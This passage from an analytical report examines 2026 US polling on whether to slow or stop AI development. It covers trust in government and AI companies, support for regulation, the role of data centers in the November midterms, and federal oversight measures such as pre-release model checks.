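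Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports answers to an open-ended question about what AI will change in the next five years. Job loss and economic displacement was the most common theme by a wide margin, but only about one in five of those who answered raised it. As with fear of catastrophe, far more people agree with the worry when asked about it than bring it up themselves.

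### How much do people expect from science?

The CBS finding about science is harder to quantify. The 71% in its May poll measures what people think AI companies are trying to do, not whether they expect the companies to succeed. Even a respondent who distrusts the companies could have answered yes, reasoning that medical breakthroughs are good publicity.

*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports surveys from August in which 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. The staff know the technology well, but they have also chosen to work on it, and many may profit if it succeeds.

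The public's lower figure doesn't rule out hope for science, since a person may expect a great discovery in 2040 but nothing remarkable before 2030. That person would see little loss in developing AI slowly until 2030, but would still expect to lose the later discoveries if development stopped for good.

However, more adults in AP-NORC's September poll prioritized protecting workers than promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce, compared with about half for promoting technological innovation.

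### Why might people reject a stop?

If most Americans think AI is bad for society and will cost jobs, it is puzzling that they don't want to stop it. CBS's results suggest an obvious explanation, that people don't want to give up the scientific advances they hope for. But people might also think AI can't be stopped, or might not want to lose tools they use every day. (The attraction of moderate answers could add to any of these.)

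The three explanations make different predictions. Each one implies that a certain group will avoid "stop", and that a certain reassurance will make "stop" more popular:

| Explanation | Who should avoid "stop" most | Reassurance that should raise support for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | People who expect scientific or medical advances | AI research in medicine and science would continue |
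| Belief that AI can't be stopped | People who think other countries or companies would carry on | Every country would comply, and inspectors could check |
| Habit | Frequent users, whatever they expect for society | The AI tools people already use would remain available |

A crosstab is enough for the second column, but the groups overlap. For instance, frequent users may also expect more from science. The evidence is therefore indirect without an experiment. One that gave each reassurance to a random part of the sample would separate the explanations much better.

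The belief that AI can't be stopped looks like the weakest of the three explanations. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, people saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet most still supported a pause. Perhaps "inevitable" meant only that development would continue unless somebody intervened. The belief also gives people little reason to choose "slow" in the CBS poll, because rivals who would ignore an American stop would presumably ignore an American slowdown too. The explanation better fits people who think companies would accept mild limits but evade severe ones.

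More evidence supports the idea that people approve of AI more as they get used to it. In March 2025, 41% told CBS that they used AI, and a year later a majority did. YouGov found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. But this doesn't show that using AI causes approval, because people who dislike AI are less likely to try it.

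Rising use also hasn't made Americans friendlier to AI. Young adults use it more than older people and have turned against it fastest, and Rutgers University found that about half of daily users are worried. The habit explanation could still hold, since motorists worry about traffic and pollution without wanting to ban cars, but many people don't depend on AI as they do on cars. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that in March only 21% thought AI affected their daily lives a lot, the same share as a year earlier, while 47% thought it affected them only a little or not at all.

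The benefits explanation has some direct support. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter the potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI.

Quinnipiac's September poll seems to count against the idea that people reject a pause because they think AI is beneficial on balance. In that poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good, and only 30% chose a pause. At least 23% therefore expected more harm than good and still didn't choose the pause, so they must have had some other reason.

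They could still have been thinking of benefits, because slowing AI might change the balance between benefits and harms. Suppose someone rates AI's benefits at 10 and its harms at 12 if development continues at its present pace, for a total of −2. Stopping gives 0. A slowdown delays some benefits, reducing them to 8, but leaves time to prevent many of the harms, reducing them to 5, for a total of +3. This person could consistently call AI harmful, reject a stop and choose "slow".

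Expected benefits are therefore the most plausible of the three explanations, since they account for both halves of the CBS headline and for the hope about science. But this explanation works only if people believe a slowdown would reduce the harms much more than the benefits. For jobs, that depends on whether workers and governments would use the extra time to prepare.

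## Whom Americans trust to act on AI, and whether opinion moves votes or policy

Most Americans doubt both the government and AI companies, the likeliest candidates to slow AI development. In its May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of adults did not expect US government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot.

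In the CBS News poll, 80% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans thought government policy would fall short. Some of that 33-point gap probably reflects opinions of the Republican president, and it could reverse under a Democrat. The parties were closer in their suspicion of AI companies, with 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans saying that the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power.

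The CBS question doesn't separate people who think the government can't regulate AI from those who think it chooses not to. The first group might not want to give officials new powers, while the second might want a law that forces officials to act. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) offers some evidence of the first view, reporting a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. But in the first of two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred state governments and 33% weren't sure. If the two polls are comparable, at least 15% of people want the federal government to lead but lack confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly.

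Voters also expect a lot of the companies they distrust. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) found that 54% of voters in May said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. People can hold a company responsible for something without trusting it, and still want outside oversight.

Amodei's independent evaluators would be roughly that kind of inspector. His proposal that companies agree to limit the speed of AI development, with the government's approval, is harder to win support for, because most Americans trust neither the companies nor the government.

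### What people want done

Support for regulation ranges from about 60% to 90%, depending on how much the question asks people to accept. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but the question mentioned no specific rule or tradeoff. When asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. By implication, at least 60% of adults both support such standards and have little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

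In July, a Rutgers University poll asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. 59% chose strict regulation, 25% chose minimal regulation, and 16% chose neither. Among those who picked one of the two, 70% favored strict regulation.

In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July. The rise could be chance, since the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of seven.

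AI enthusiasts are less likely than other Americans to want more regulation, but many do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country said the government had done too little.

It is less clear how urgently people want AI rules. Balara reported that 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. Among voters under 30, 69% gave one of those two answers, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over, although young adults have turned against AI fastest. Perhaps young voters want rules but have more pressing problems, such as rent. The question can't show this because it mentioned no other issue.

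Trump's main argument against slowing AI was competition with China, which the public gives a lower priority than he does. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while Ortutay and Sanders reported that slightly under half said the same of competing with China. So at least three in ten gave human control one of those two ratings and gave competition with China a lower one. But respondents rated each goal separately and were not asked how much of the American lead they would give up for safety.

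Americans are also more divided over working with foreign governments. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while the same share of Republicans chose independence. Any slowdown that depends on a treaty with China would therefore start with much less support than the 86% for safety standards.

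### Neither party has the advantage

AP-NORC asked in late September which party would do a better job of handling AI. The Democratic Party got 23% and the Republican Party 21%, while 39% said neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Most respondents (67%) disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 31% approved.

Trump was unpopular on most subjects by then, and many people who disapprove of a president will disapprove of his record on any issue, so the 67% is not a reliable measure of opposition to his refusal to slow AI. The spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives some idea of how much party loyalty affects such judgments. The center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that she would. That 65-point gap was large,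 but it was the smallest of the eight. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points.

Republicans now also trust AI itself more than Democrats do. Rutgers University found that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Support for strict regulation remained similar in the two parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. That agreement may not last if Republican voters' confidence in AI keeps rising.

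### How much AI mattered to voters in November

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. An issue can have broad agreement without being salient. For example, large majorities of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales for years, but Congress has not required them.

The economy was voters' top issue in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. About four in ten called it the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Pollsters' questions about AI were mostly about data centers, and the results look contradictory. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collected most of the figures below, and the last comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

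| Poll | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC News exit poll | Crucial factor only | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced vote a lot or some | 57% |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Positions influenced vote, after a chance to say they didn't | 33% |
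| TrueDot.ai | Data centers the most important issue in vote | 3% |
| NBC News poll, October | AI data centers the most important issue facing the country | 3% |

Much of the contradiction comes from differences in the questions. The exit poll and the AP poll give nearly the same figure if only "crucial" answers are counted. TrueDot's two figures come from a split-ballot experiment on 1,952 registered voters. One half had to say how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. The other half could first say that the positions had made no difference, and many did. If the design effect was the same as in CBS's May poll, the margin of error on the 24-point difference would be between five and six points, so wording alone accounts for most of the difference. OpenAI paid for the experiment and had an interest in a low number, but a sponsor can't easily bias the difference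 between two random halves.

AI's 56% in the NBC exit poll is modest compared with the scores for other issues. In the same poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

None of these questions measures how much voters cared about the pace of AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, the most common answer, and 15% said harm from AI. If the 3% who put data centers first had the same worries as everyone else, about one voter in 200 voted mainly on data centers because of what AI might do. This is a rough estimate, since people who care most about an issue may well differ from the rest, but the true figure is probably small.

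The two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center are better evidence that views on data centers are separate from views on AI, because mostly the same people answered both surveys. Between late winter and early summer, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

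### Did data centers decide any contests?

They did when voters could decide on them directly. Lundry tracked 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on election day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for data centers, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. (Ballotpedia, an online reference on elections, counted 40 wins out of 41, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).)

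Those voters didn't follow the pattern of "slow but not stop". The four measures that banned data centers of any size averaged 78%, and the seven moratoriums and pauses averaged 74%. The four-point difference means little, because the measures were in different towns and each voter could only say yes or no to one proposal. But a complete ban clearly didn't deter these voters. Someone can reject a nearby data center without giving up AI because the developer can build it elsewhere, which a national stop would not allow.

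A Stockton University poll also found more opposition to data centers closer to home. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. The 47 measures, which drew some 260,000 votes in total, also came from places where someone cared enough to organise a vote, so they can't represent the national electorate.

Candidates are harder to judge because they run on many issues at once. The case that data centers helped to decide their races rests mainly on these results:

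- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". A memo from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck.
- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions.
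- In Georgia, Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates, for the first time since 1996. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes data centers' effect on bills as a flashpoint in the commission's elections the year before.

Georgia is probably the best of the three examples, since much of the commission's job concerns electricity. Even there, voters may have been angry about their bills for other reasons, or angry at Trump.

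National exit polls don't settle whether opposition to data centers changed votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that this opposition benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democratic candidates. But that would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue. The exit poll found opposition among 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. In a hypothetical electorate of 40% Democrats, 25% independents and 35% Republicans, where partisans vote for their own party and independents split evenly, about 59% of data center opponents would vote Democratic, compared with 52.5% of all voters.

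NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research survey for Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, in which battleground voters favoured Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. That lead is much larger than the two-point lead on AI that AP-NORC found nationally in September. The difference could come from the campaign, the choice of battlegrounds or the narrower subject. Preferring a party on one issue also doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

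Reason argues that data centers did matter, but it acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the ads no longer distinguished Democrats from their opponents. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message. Either explanation would make the ads look less effective than they were, but the same pattern would appear if the ads didn't work.

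An issue can still decide an election without ranking high on most voters' lists. Brown's five-point lead would have vanished if slightly more than 2.5% of voters had switched to Husted. If 3% of Ohioans put data centers first, they could account for that lead, but only if nearly all of them would otherwise have voted Republican. More plausibly, data centers added to a wider complaint about prices. Lundry calls it "an affordability election" in which data centers were the part voters could see, which fits the polls better than calling it a vote on AI.

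Politicians reacted to the issue whether or not it decided their races. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centers, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers. Of the 34 winning governors counted by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, and its allied groups spent millions on races across the country, but Ruddock found that they achieved little.

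### Has any policy slowed AI?

Federal policy before the election relied mainly on voluntary agreements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credited the order with providing the basis for workable oversight but criticised it for leaving the framework optional.

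In practice, companies had less choice than the order implied. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the clearest case, the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models that June. OpenAI then limited the first release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing what amounted to a licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. The government was doing more than its critics in the polls may have realised, but the way it acted gave them little reason for confidence.

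Even a strict check before release may not slow development much. If models due in January, April and July each come out a month late, users still get a new one every three months. During the delay, the lab can use the finished model to help build the next one. A check slows development only if it holds up training, or if a lab has to repair one model before starting on its successor. The speed limit Amodei proposed would apply inside the labs, which release rules don't cover.

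On 29 September, eleven days after CBS published its poll, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards at the White House. The standards are voluntary, though described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. The agreement also left enforcement to the executives whom 74% of the public distrusted in a Quinnipiac poll published the next day.

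The talks with China produced no limit on speed either. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC they wanted the same thing. That goal could be the start of an agreement on pace, but both governments could endorse it and still develop AI as fast as they can.

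The new governors may do more to slow AI than any of this. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that tech analysts expected Democratic victories in several states to slow data center construction. Training stronger models takes more computing power, so a shortage of data centers would eventually slow the labs. The effect could be small if developers move to friendlier states or abroad, and it would take time because existing data centers will keep running. It would also be a poor substitute for the slowdown Amodei wanted, because labs short of computing power might cut safety research before they cut training.

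There is no sign that any officeholder cited the CBS poll when making these decisions. The executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models came months before it. The White House signing came soon after, but company leaders, their employees and members of Congress had also been demanding action. The result hardly resembled what respondents had asked for. Crowley's change of mind suggests that politicians respond more readily to an opponent who raises the issue in their own race than to national polls.

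Democrats won control of Congress in November, and survey researchers writing for TPM argue that the party now has an electoral reason to regulate AI. But Trump can veto a bill that slows development, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. Most Republican voters want strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers. Most also opposed a data center in their own community, but CBS found that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Republicans in Congress who side with Trump on the pace of AI therefore have little reason yet to fear losing these voters.
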